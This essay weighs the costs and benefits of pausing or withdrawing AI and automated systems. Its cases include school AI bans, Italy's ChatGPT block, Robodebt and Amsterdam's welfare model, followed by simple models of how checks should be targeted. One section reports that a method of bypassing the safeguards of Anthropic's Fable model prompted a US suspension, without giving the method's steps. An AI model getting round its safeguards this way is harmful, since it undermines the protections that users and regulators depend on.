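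The moratorium is a poor example of overcorrection. The mayor's main objection would stand even if AI made fewer errors, because a tutor that never made a mistake could spare children even more of the struggle than a poor one. The city also says it will adopt technology that helps pupils learn, so he was not refusing AI on principle. Jean-Claude Brizard, head of the education nonprofit Digital Promise, nevertheless told Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, that the policy felt like a "knee-jerk reaction" to fears about AI. His more substantial objection was that richer families would teach their children to use AI at home while poor children went without.

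Whether the moratorium is wise depends on whether AI helps or harms younger pupils' learning, and the research is mixed. Some studies have found that personalised AI tutors improve learning, while others have linked AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). The moratorium covers both reading tutors and programs that draft essays, but the difference in findings is a reason to judge them separately.

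The city may also learn less from it than its one-year limit suggests. The pilots are all in high schools, so they cannot show whether Amira helps six-year-olds to read. The city could compare younger pupils' results with those of earlier years, but it introduced screen-time limits at the same time, which might explain any change. The pilots also limit pupils to 15 minutes of Quill a week, or about nine hours in a school year, so a disappointing result would not rule out a benefit from heavier use.

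A better design would have kept a few closely supervised tools in some randomly chosen elementary schools and compared those schools with the rest. It would probably have met resistance. Kelly Clancy, who founded a parents' group that campaigned for restrictions, already objects that the pilots make high-school pupils "guinea pigs". But if no elementary pupils use the tools, the city will have little new evidence for deciding whether to lift the ban.

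Clancy argues that restrictions can also push companies to remove the worst features of their products, as Education Week (2026) reports. With some 900,000 pupils, the city has the bargaining power to do this, and it says it will work with companies whose products fall short of its standards. Such changes would be a real benefit of the pause, though nobody can yet say whether companies will respond.

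### Los Angeles and Frederick County

Los Angeles, the second-largest US school district, announced a moratorium on the same day as New York, surprising its own school board. Until then, pupils aged 13 and over could use AI under supervision after completing a lesson on digital citizenship. In June 2026 the board had voted unanimously to limit screen time, but its resolution set no limits on AI and left the subject to a new committee. At the committee's first meeting, administrators revealed that they had already blocked generative AI for every pupil on district devices. According to *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026), they acted on their own authority, in the spirit of the screen-time vote. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium rewrote their speeches to thank the district.

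The district had an embarrassing AI failure in 2024. It launched a chatbot called Ed in March and withdrew it about three months later, when the start-up that built it ran out of money. But officials did not give that as the reason for the moratorium. A spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restrictions would remain while the district reviewed how AI was used in teaching and what safeguards it needed. Like New York's policy, the moratorium was a response to worries about screens and learning, so it should not be called an overcorrection.

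The moratorium is still a weaker pause than New York's. The committee has a question to answer and owes the board its recommendations by the end of the school year. But the moratorium covers all ages, although the district already had a rule that kept AI from younger children, and it includes no pilots from which the committee could learn. Officials have not said what was wrong with the old rule. Two board members who supported the restrictions, Kelly Gonez and Nick Melvoin, had not known about them, and Melvoin said he was uncomfortable that a step of this size had not come from the board.

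Frederick County, Maryland, comes closer to an overcorrection. In July 2026 its school system was considering Google's Gemini chatbot and planned an advisory group to monitor how schools used AI, according to Cecil TV's *Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies*. When the school year began, the school system let middle- and high-school pupils use Gemini with a teacher's permission. A few weeks later, on 7 October, the school board voted 6–1 to ban pupils in all grades from using AI, according to *Frederick County School Board votes to ban AI use* (Rajaee, 2026).

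TechSpot's *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI* (2026) reports that one board member objected that the schools had introduced Gemini without warning parents, even though people had used AI to make inappropriate images of students and to bully others, and AI had given bad mental health advice. Another complaint was that teachers could not switch Gemini off on pupils' devices. Some board members also worried more generally about AI's effects on children.

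The images and the bad advice were failures, or misuses, of AI in general, and the board member did not say that Gemini had caused either in Frederick County. Distrust seems to have spread from other systems to Gemini, as in the studies by Longoni and colleagues. That was partly reasonable, because general-purpose chatbots share many weaknesses and Gemini might well give a distressed teenager bad advice. But Scott Murphy, the district's director of curriculum, said it had chosen Gemini because no other tool it evaluated met the state's safety and privacy standards. A judgement about Gemini should have considered that.

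The district could also have responded to the complaints more narrowly, by suspending Gemini until teachers could switch it off, telling parents about it, and then reopening it in the high schools. Its leadership recommended a ban only up to fifth grade, and most board members seemed to be leaning towards a limit of eighth grade. According to an editorial reprinted in the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *What other newspapers are saying* (2026), four high-school teachers asked for a full ban during the public comments. After the board's student member said she would prefer one too, several members agreed, and the member who had proposed the eighth-grade limit withdrew his motion and proposed a full ban.

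None of this proves that the members were avoiding blame. They may have found the teachers and the student persuasive, and member Jaime Brennan said she had always wanted a full ban. The editorial supports the decision. Rae Gallagher, who cast the only vote against it, cited the existing safeguards and AI's value as a study aid, and feared that the ban would leave high-school pupils less prepared for college.

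The ban's breadth is hard to justify under the test for overcorrection if the board was reacting to the reported harms, but easier to justify if it feared that AI lets pupils skip the work of learning. The editorial calls the ban right "at least for now", but doesn't mention an end date or a question the board wants to answer. The exceptions make the ban considerably less strict, because pupils may use AI for lessons about AI and where a course requires it, and the superintendent can approve other uses. Schools could therefore allow much of the banned use again without another board vote.

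### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government cut off two of Anthropic's Claude models because of a reported weakness in their safeguards. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the general public, while Mythos 5, which has the same underlying capabilities but fewer restrictions, was available only to selected organisations. On 12 June, the government ordered it to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

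The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the trigger to be a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which someone used the method to find a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without any such method, and that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone.

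Anthropic had a lot to lose from the order, so its account needs outside support, and only a little is available. Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, cites press reports that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found the method, and that Amazon had alerted the government. Katie Moussouris, who runs a cybersecurity firm and had seen the research, said it had produced information about a handful of vulnerabilities. But she had received the report from Anthropic, and neither she nor Anthropic could know what else the government had seen.

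Masnick also notes that Anthropic had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that the Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk. This political dispute gives some reason to doubt that the weakness was the only motive, but it doesn't show that the security concern was false.

In late June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access for all its users on 1 July, 19 days after the order. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company promised to give federal authorities its most advanced models to test before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others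 on a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* adds that Anthropic tightened its safeguards.

The test is harder to apply here than to the imaginary pharmacy because the danger was that hostile users might misuse the models, rather than that ordinary users might accept wrong answers. It requires comparing the harm attackers could do with Fable to the harm they could do with whatever else was available. If Anthropic was right that other models could do the same, the order gave almost no protection and deprived every legitimate user of the product. A short pause was sensible, however, if the method exposed more than the demonstration showed, because nobody can undo an attack. The public record does not show which was true.

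In the government's favour, it lifted the controls after less than three weeks of work with the company, so this was a pause rather than a standing ban. But the controls were broader than they had to be, at least for Mythos. Anthropic had run an earlier version of Mythos for a closed group of organisations, and the government's first step in easing the controls in June was to return to much the same arrangement. It could have ordered that on 12 June and let vetted American users keep their access.

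The government also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The request is consistent with concern about a hazard shared by several companies' models, but it does not explain why the government treated OpenAI and Anthropic so differently.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's experiment with a fraud-detection model is unusual because the city tried the model alongside its existing method before deciding whether to adopt it. The main source is a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

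Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and refer suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to make these referrals more fairly and accurately. The city had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, a scandal that led the government to resign in 2021. Smart Check scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and whether they had claimed benefits before. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes.

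The team trained the model on the results of about 3,400 past investigations. The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The team corrected this by giving some past cases more weight in the training data. In 2023, the city tried the revised model on new applications for three months. In this pilot, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It would also have sent more people to investigators, and it was no better than the caseworkers at choosing them. The city abandoned the model after the pilot.

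The city did not overcorrect. It had compared the system with what would actually be used in its place, found no advantage, and stopped before relying on it. The pilot lasted only three months, and a pilot of that size includes few wrongly flagged people in any one group, so chance may account for part of the new bias. But the city still needed evidence that the model was an improvement, and more of the same data might have shown only that it was equally good.

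The decision did not make welfare checks in Amsterdam fair. The first model had learned from investigations that caseworkers had started, so its bias against people with a migration background may have come from them. There are other possible explanations, such as real differences in how often past investigators had found errors. Judging whether applicants are now better off would require the caseworkers' own rate of wrongful referrals for each group, and there is much less public evidence on that than on the model. Designers can adjust a model once they find a bias in it, but the caseworkers went on referring people as before.

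### Samsung's ban on outside chatbots

Companies have often blocked chatbots for reasons that have little to do with wrong answers. In March 2023 Samsung allowed engineers in its semiconductor division to use ChatGPT. Within about three weeks, Korean newspapers reported three leaks. Two employees had pasted in confidential code, and another had submitted a meeting record to be summarised. Samsung first limited the length of the questions its staff could send. In early May, Bloomberg reported on a memo that banned ChatGPT and similar services on company devices and internal networks.

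The memo said that Samsung could not easily retrieve or delete data stored on another company's servers, and that the ban was temporary while the company worked on a secure alternative. In November 2023 Samsung presented Gauss, a set of its own models that employees were already using for tasks such as writing emails and code. Samsung thus relaxed its restriction on generative AI without having to trust outside services again.

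Samsung's ban does well on most of the test. It made sense to cover ChatGPT's rivals too, because every outside chatbot posed the same hazard of sending the text to another company. Allowing outside tools for harmless material would have relied on employees to recognise what was confidential, which they had already failed to do. Samsung had tried a milder limit first, and it used the time during the ban to build something that removed the hazard. It is unknown what the engineers lost in the meantime.

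JPMorgan Chase followed a similar course without any reported leak. The bank restricted ChatGPT in February 2023 as part of its normal controls on outside software. By the summer of 2024 it had given more than 60,000 employees an assistant that ran on OpenAI's models inside the bank's own system.

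## What is lost by stopping, and by not stopping

Few institutions measure what they lose when they withdraw an AI system, and Samsung was no exception. The loss is the difference between what happened after the withdrawal and what would have happened if the system had stayed on. Since nobody can observe the second of these, researchers have to estimate it. For a system that handles *n* cases a year, the basic calculation is

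cost of stopping = n × (harm per case from the replacement − harm per case from the system)

The imaginary clinic misses 15 tumours a year without the tool and 8 with it, so stopping would mean seven more missed tumours a year. If a faulty update raised the number missed with the tool to 40, stopping would mean 25 fewer. The same subtraction therefore covers both overcorrection and the opposite mistake of continuing to use a harmful tool.

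When an AI tool is withdrawn, it is hard to know what will replace it. A tired radiologist may miss more than a rested one, and a few doctors may quietly consult a chatbot instead. Withdrawal can also protect something that has no error rate, such as privacy, and a comparison of error rates leaves that benefit out.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a data breach at ChatGPT exposed some users' personal details and chat queries. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy while it investigated. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users.

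The breach prompted the order, but the Garante's objections went well beyond it. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) reports that the Garante found OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data, and had no way to check users' ages. Its only objection about wrong answers was that ChatGPT gave false information about people.

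OpenAI offered on 3 April to meet the Garante, and they held a video conference two days later. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which set the terms for ChatGPT's return to Italy, contained nine measures, seven of which OpenAI had to carry out by 30 April. It had to publish a notice explaining its use of data, stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and let people object to the use of their data for training, whether or not they used ChatGPT. It also had to let people have false information about themselves corrected or, if that was technically impossible, deleted. Finally, it had to require Italian users to state their age before regaining access.

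ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, two days before the deadline (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*). The other two measures were still to come: a public information campaign and a proper age-verification system, without which a 12-year-old could get in by typing a false date of birth.

Italy's block on ChatGPT was well designed as a pause. It had specific conditions, a deadline and an end, and it quickly won concessions. Some reached beyond Italy, since OpenAI gave all European users a form to keep their chats out of training, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. But the block was also very broad. It shut out adults writing code along with the children it was partly meant to protect, and it could not affect data that OpenAI had already used for training. The Garante might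 have won the same concessions by threatening a block, although a threat might not have brought OpenAI to a meeting within a week.

The courts have not settled whether the underlying complaints were right. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to report the breach. In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine because the Irish authority had become responsible for OpenAI in February 2024, before the Garante reached its decision. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with privacy law, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out.

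### What Italian developers lost

The block gave economists a rare natural experiment, because Italy suddenly lost an AI tool that its neighbours kept. They could estimate its effect by comparing changes in the two places:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (neighbours after − neighbours before)

If Italian output fell by 10% in a week when French output fell by 4% because of Easter, the estimated effect of the block is a fall of about 6%. The method assumes that without the block, Italian output would have followed the same course as its neighbours' output.

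The most widely quoted result is that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% after the block. It comes from an April 2023 paper covering some 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and the fall lasted only two working days. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) has since replaced that paper. It uses a larger sample and finds no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studies the same block over a longer period and finds a moderate loss.

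| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared Italy with | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before and after | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Main measure | Whether a user produced anything that day | Number of contributions each week |
| All developers | No significant change | Down 6.4% |
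| Less experienced developers | Output and quality up | Output down 15.2% |

The two papers disagree most about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced Italians became about two percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, from a base of about 23%. Project owners also accepted more of their suggested changes, and the evidence for this second result was stronger after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to errors in ChatGPT's code that they could not recognise, though ChatGPT may also have distracted them. Bonabi and colleagues found that novices suffered most from the block and had not fully recovered four weeks after it ended.

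Bonabi and colleagues argue that the results differ because four days are too few to show an effect on work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. But they found a fall of 8.7% in the first week of the block alone, larger than their figure for the whole month. The length of the study therefore cannot be the full explanation.

The choice of measure might also matter. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure would miss a programmer's drop from ten changes a day to six, because six still counts as producing something. But they report broadly similar results when they count actions instead, and when they leave out any one of the comparison countries. The papers also define inexperience differently. One counts everyone who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, about half the sample, while the other counts only the newest quarter. That could explain a difference in the size of the effect,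 but it is hard to see how the newest quarter could lose so much while the newer half as a whole gained.

The 6.4% was also not spread evenly over the block. Bonabi and colleagues' weekly estimates show a clear fall in the first week, a less certain one in the fourth, and no detectable change in between. The fourth week included 25 April, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France, which supplied most of the comparison group. The researchers adjusted for the number of working days, but that would not account for Italians who also took the Monday off for a long weekend.

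Both papers measure the effect on all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of Italian developers had relied on it and all of them lost access, an average fall of 6.4% across all developers would mean a fall of about 19% among those who had relied on it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) lists the inclusion of non-users among the limits of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study, and adds that the block was short and easy to get round.

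Many Italians tried to get round the block. On the first working day after it began, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher on Google's scale than the estimated level without a block. Over the week, they averaged about 21 points higher. Kreitmeir and Raschky also estimate that use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to an anonymous network, rose by roughly 9%. These figures cover all internet users, and a search for a VPN does not prove that anyone used one. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, remained available. The studies therefore measure the cost of making one AI tool harder to reach, which is probably lower than the cost of doing without AI.

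So a loss of half is not credible, but it is hard to tell from the evidence whether there was a small loss or none. The evidence also concerns the ChatGPT of early 2023, and coding models have improved so much since then that neither paper is a good guide to how large the loss from a similar block would be now.

### Analysts and investors

The evidence from finance is more consistent. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian and foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the block, the Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts, and forecasts became less accurate. The effect was stronger among analysts whose earlier reports showed signs of AI use, as one would expect if the block was the cause. The gap between the buying and selling prices of shares also widened, a sign that investors were less sure what the shares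 were worth.

An earlier working paper by the same team found a more dramatic effect. According to WashU, where Bertomeu teaches, shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI returned 8.7% less than similar European shares during the month. A month's lost work would be worth only a tiny fraction of a company's value, so it cannot explain a gap that large. Investors may have feared that the block would last or that stricter rules would follow. If so, much of the loss came from uncertainty about when the block would end, and a regulator could reduce that uncertainty by announcing on the first day, instead of the twelfth, the terms for lifting the block.

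Bertomeu criticised the Garante for acting without doing a cost-benefit analysis or consulting those affected. The complaint is reasonable, but his team's studies measure only the costs of the block, not what Italians gained in privacy, so they cannot show that the block was a mistake.

### What refusal would forgo

Randomised trials give a better estimate of what people lose by refusing an AI system, because chance decides who gets it. One of the largest took place in Sweden's breast-screening programme. In one arm, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal there. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, and usually only the riskiest went to two radiologists, who could also see the areas the AI had marked.

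The researchers first checked that this was safe. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both arms. In a later analysis, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not always a benefit. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Gommers and colleagues (2026), who published the full results in *The Lancet*, found that screening with AI detected 80.5% of the combined total of screen-detected and interval cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading.

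For every 100,000 women screened, the figures imply about 140 more cancers found at screening but only about 20 fewer interval cancers. The 12% difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. Many of the other 120 or so would presumably have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have. The European panel is optimistic because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests finding them early was useful. The trial does not yet show how many lives this saves.

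A screening programme that gave up such a system after one shocking miss would therefore lose some early diagnoses. Its radiologists would also have nearly 80% more to read than they did with the AI. In a country short of radiologists, this could mean longer waits for everyone. But the trial tested one system in one well-run programme with experienced readers, so a hospital elsewhere would have to check that its own results were similar.

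Child protection is a harder test because an agency can do serious harm either by ignoring a report, which may leave a child with a violent parent, or by investigating too readily, which frightens innocent families. *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2022) describes a randomised trial involving 4,681 children who had been reported to a US agency. For some of the children, the staff deciding whether to investigate could see an algorithm's estimate of the child's risk. Giving staff the tool reduced hospitalisations for injuries by 32% and narrowed racial disparities in the agency's contact with families.

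Serious injuries are rare, so the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger. The trial also tested staff using the tool, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if the algorithm decided alone. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that removing an algorithm from a sensitive decision is the cautious choice. In 2022 Oregon dropped its own child-protection algorithm a few weeks after the Associated Press reported concerns about racial bias in a different tool, used in Pennsylvania. Oregon's tool may have been worse than the one in the trial. But if it was equally good, removing it harmed some children, though nobody could have identified which ones.

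### Waiting for a safer system

A trial can compare a system with its replacement today, but it cannot show what happens over decades if people refuse to use a system until it is nearly perfect. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, modelled this question for driverless cars. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across hundreds of scenarios, allowing them earlier almost always saved more lives, in some cases more than half a million over several decades.

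Very little of the estimated saving in lives came from the cars' initial 10% safety advantage. About 37,000 people a year then died on US roads. If cars that were 10% safer had done a tenth of the driving, they would have prevented about 370 of those deaths. The large totals came from assuming that the cars would spread widely and keep improving, and that they would improve sooner if they were already on the road. Gans makes the same argument for learning through use. If engineers could have made the same progress with simulations and test drivers, waiting would have led to far fewer extra deaths.

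The model is now mainly of historical interest. It assumed driverless cars would be on sale from 2020, which did not happen, and by Waymo's own analysis, its robotaxis already far exceed the 10% threshold. The model's results also depend on the public tolerating the deaths the cars cause. If an early crash led a government to ban them for ten years, introducing them too soon could lead to more deaths than waiting.

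Researchers have estimated the cost of such a reaction outside AI. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors, and by May 2012 none was running. Power companies burned more imported fuel and raised their prices, by as much as 38% in some regions. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that higher prices led people to use less heating, which caused at least 1,280 additional deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. The data came from 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country reacted in the same way, the total would be about 4,600, more than the paper attributes to the accident itself.

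The estimate is more solid than Zeckhauser and Sunstein's comparison for Three Mile Island, which did not quantify the harm from replacing nuclear power. But it leaves out deaths from the replacement plants' pollution, which would raise the estimated harm of the shutdown, and the chance that the shutdown prevented a second accident, which would lower it. The government was also asking people to save electricity, and the effect of that appeal is difficult to separate from the effect of prices. The shutdown did not make the deaths inevitable, since the government could have paid poorer households' heating bills. Inspecting every reactor after an earthquake had destroyed one plant's defences was sensible, but the figure covers the whole period, and the study does not show when the shutdown stopped being a justified pause.

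### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to reclaim money from people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme used a simple calculation and no machine learning, but it shows what can happen when an institution keeps using an automated system after it should have stopped.

Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office held only yearly totals. The scheme divided each person's yearly income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight. This works for someone with a steady wage. But suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the second half. Averaging makes it look as though she earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. If the rules reduce her benefit by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$150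 a fortnight, she appears to owe A$425 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in total, when she actually owes nothing.

Officials had used averaging before, but had generally checked suspicious cases by hand, for example by asking employers for pay records. The new scheme left it to recipients to prove the figure wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. This was a common-cause failure, because one false assumption produced the same kind of error in every case where income was uneven.

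In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that using averages in this way was inconsistent with the law. By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many complaints. That March, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average was not enough to prove a debt. An appeal would have put the question before a higher court, but the government did not appeal and continued the scheme. In April 2017, the national ombudsman recommended clearer letters and better support for recipients, but did not call for the scheme to stop. The government did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

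By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, according to the judge who approved a settlement in 2021. Some of these people had been overpaid and did owe money, but the government had no lawful basis for the amounts it demanded. A royal commission, which in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

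Reacting too late allows harm to continue after the evidence already justifies stopping. A halt after Carney's ruling would have prevented about A$1.1 billion of the claims if the government had claimed the money at an even pace from July 2015. It did not, so this figure is only a rough guide. A halt would also have left undetected any real overpayments that the older, slower checks missed. Those overpayments were evidently modest, since the royal commission calculated that the scheme cost the government about A$565 million more than it saved.

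Robodebt's errors were obvious to the people who received the letters, yet the scheme ran for years without the abrupt withdrawal that follows a chatbot's blunder. One reason is that false debts looked like successes to the department, which counted them as money recovered unless recipients could disprove them. Many people paid because they could not find their payslips or assumed the government must be right.

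### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority made a similar mistake with parents who claimed help with childcare costs. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score claims for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined the highest-scoring claims. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk, and that the officials received no explanation for a high score. They had little basis for disagreeing with the model, and a claim it had singled out was likely to look suspicious from the start.

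The repayment demands that followed did most of the damage. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, even when the unproven amount was small, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back, which could mean tens of thousands of euros. It often refused instalment plans to people it believed had acted deliberately. Some families lost their homes or jobs, and many spent years in debt.

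The authority had clear warnings by 2017. That March, one of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised that it had acted wrongly in a case involving several hundred families and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the advice, and parliament did not see it until years later. In August, the national ombudsman published a critical report on the same case and also recommended compensation. The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019, which made it easier for officials to believe they were following the law. The authority stopped using the risk model in 2020.

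The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, up from an early estimate of 26,000 that is still often cited, and it owes each of them at least €30,000. The delay was expensive for the state as well as the families, because officials now have to reconstruct cases that are ten or more years old.

However, only some of this harm resulted from the failure to switch off an algorithm. The model selected some of the parents for scrutiny, but officials selected others, including the families in Palmen's case, who were suspected because of the agency that provided their childcare. The repayment rule applied to everyone. If the authority had withdrawn the model in 2017 and changed nothing else, it would have spared some of the parents the model later selected, but officials would have continued to ruin others over missing receipts.

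## Whether swings in use weaken oversight

An organisation that relies too heavily on an AI system and then abandons it suffers first from overreliance and then from disuse. A stronger claim is that swinging between heavy reliance and refusal itself weakens oversight, so that people who do it catch fewer errors over time than people who practise steady, calibrated scepticism. Calibrated scepticism means doubting an output more when it is more likely to be wrong or when an error would do more harm.

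Nobody seems to have tested directly whether swings in use weaken oversight. A proper test would randomly assign teams to swing or stay steady for several months and count the errors they missed, but de Jong points out that most research on reliance covers a single session. Passi and Vorvoreanu describe how a swing could begin when people accept wrong outputs, the errors cause trouble, and people lose trust in the system. Their account does not establish whether people then become worse at catching errors.

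### Planned breaks from automation

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people and machines take turns at a task. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), participants worked in a flight simulator for three 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel themselves while an automated system monitored the engines, and they were supposed to notice when it failed. For the first 40 minutes, they noticed few of its failures.

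One group then took over the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over, and a third group left the automation on throughout. Once the automation resumed, the first two groups caught significantly more of its failures.

A short return to manual work can therefore improve oversight. But the people who never took over were complacent, so the experiment compares a break with steady overreliance, not with calibrated scepticism. A planned ten-minute break is also very different from a year-long ban.

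*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies that compared this kind of switching with constant automation or constant manual work. Switching improved safety measures by about 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who switched would do better than one who did not roughly 58% of the time. Laboratory studies can seldom count accidents, so most of these measures were substitutes, such as how well people responded when the automation failed.

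How the switch happened also mattered. Some researchers warned that people might fail to take over if the automation changed in ways they did not expect. In one study, frequent or unexplained changes made users distrust the automation. An overnight ban is probably more like those changes than like a scheduled break.

### When steadiness helps

A simple model shows what the claim requires. Let *r* be the share of outputs that people accept without checking, and *r\** the share that would be best. Suppose the loss is

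(r − r*)²

If the best share is 60%, an organisation that alternates between 90% and 30% is always 0.3 away from it, so its average loss is 0.3², or 0.09. An organisation that stays at 70% loses only 0.01, but one that stays at 20% loses 0.16, nearly twice as much as the one that alternates. In general, swinging by *d* on either side of the best level gives an average loss of *d*², and a steady error of *e* gives a loss of *e*², so staying steady is better only if *e* is smaller than *d*.

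An organisation can also swing around the wrong level. If its average reliance is off by *e* and it swings by *d* around that average, its loss is

½[(e + d)² + (e − d)²] = e² + d²

For any given average level of reliance, the swings add *d*².

This result depends on squaring the distance, which assumes that each further step away from the best level does more harm than the last. If the loss were proportional to the distance, an organisation that alternated between 70% and 90% would lose as much as one that stayed at 80%. The model also assumes that the best level never changes. If a software update makes the system much worse, calibrated scepticism requires a sharp cut in reliance.

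### Where the checks go

Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 decisions a month for a benefits office and gets 50 of them wrong. Staff working without it would get 100 wrong. The staff have time to check 200 of its drafts, and they catch 80% of the wrong ones they check.

| What the office does | Errors left per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| Accepts every draft | 50 |
| Refuses to use the system | 100 |
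| Accepts everything one month and refuses the next | 75 on average |
| Checks 200 drafts at random | 42 |
| Checks the 200 drafts most likely to be wrong | 22 |

Random checks cover about ten of the wrong drafts and catch eight. In the last row, staff are assumed to know the system's weaknesses well enough that their checks cover 35 of the wrong drafts and catch 28.

Alternating leads to 75 errors, many more than either kind of checking. The swings themselves are not the cause, since an office that split its cases evenly between the system and its staff every month would also end up with 75 errors. The office in the last row does better because it knows which cases to check.

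Steady checking can still matter when extra checks bring less and less benefit. Suppose the 400 most suspicious drafts include 43 of the wrong ones, only eight more than the first 200. Staff who checked 400 drafts one month and none the next would leave an average of 33 errors a month. If they checked 200 every month, they would leave 22.

Random checking achieves little because it treats every draft as equally doubtful. It can even do harm, because checkers make mistakes too. If staff wrongly change 5% of the correct drafts they check, random checking introduces between nine and ten new errors and leaves about 52 in total, slightly more than accepting every draft. Checking the most suspicious drafts would leave about 30.

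Steady use with random checks can also be worse than refusing to use the system. If an update raises the system's errors from 50 to 200, random checking leaves 168 errors, alternating between use and refusal leaves 150, and refusal leaves 100. Well-aimed checks would leave 88 if they still covered 70% of the errors, but an office without well-aimed checks should stop using the system.

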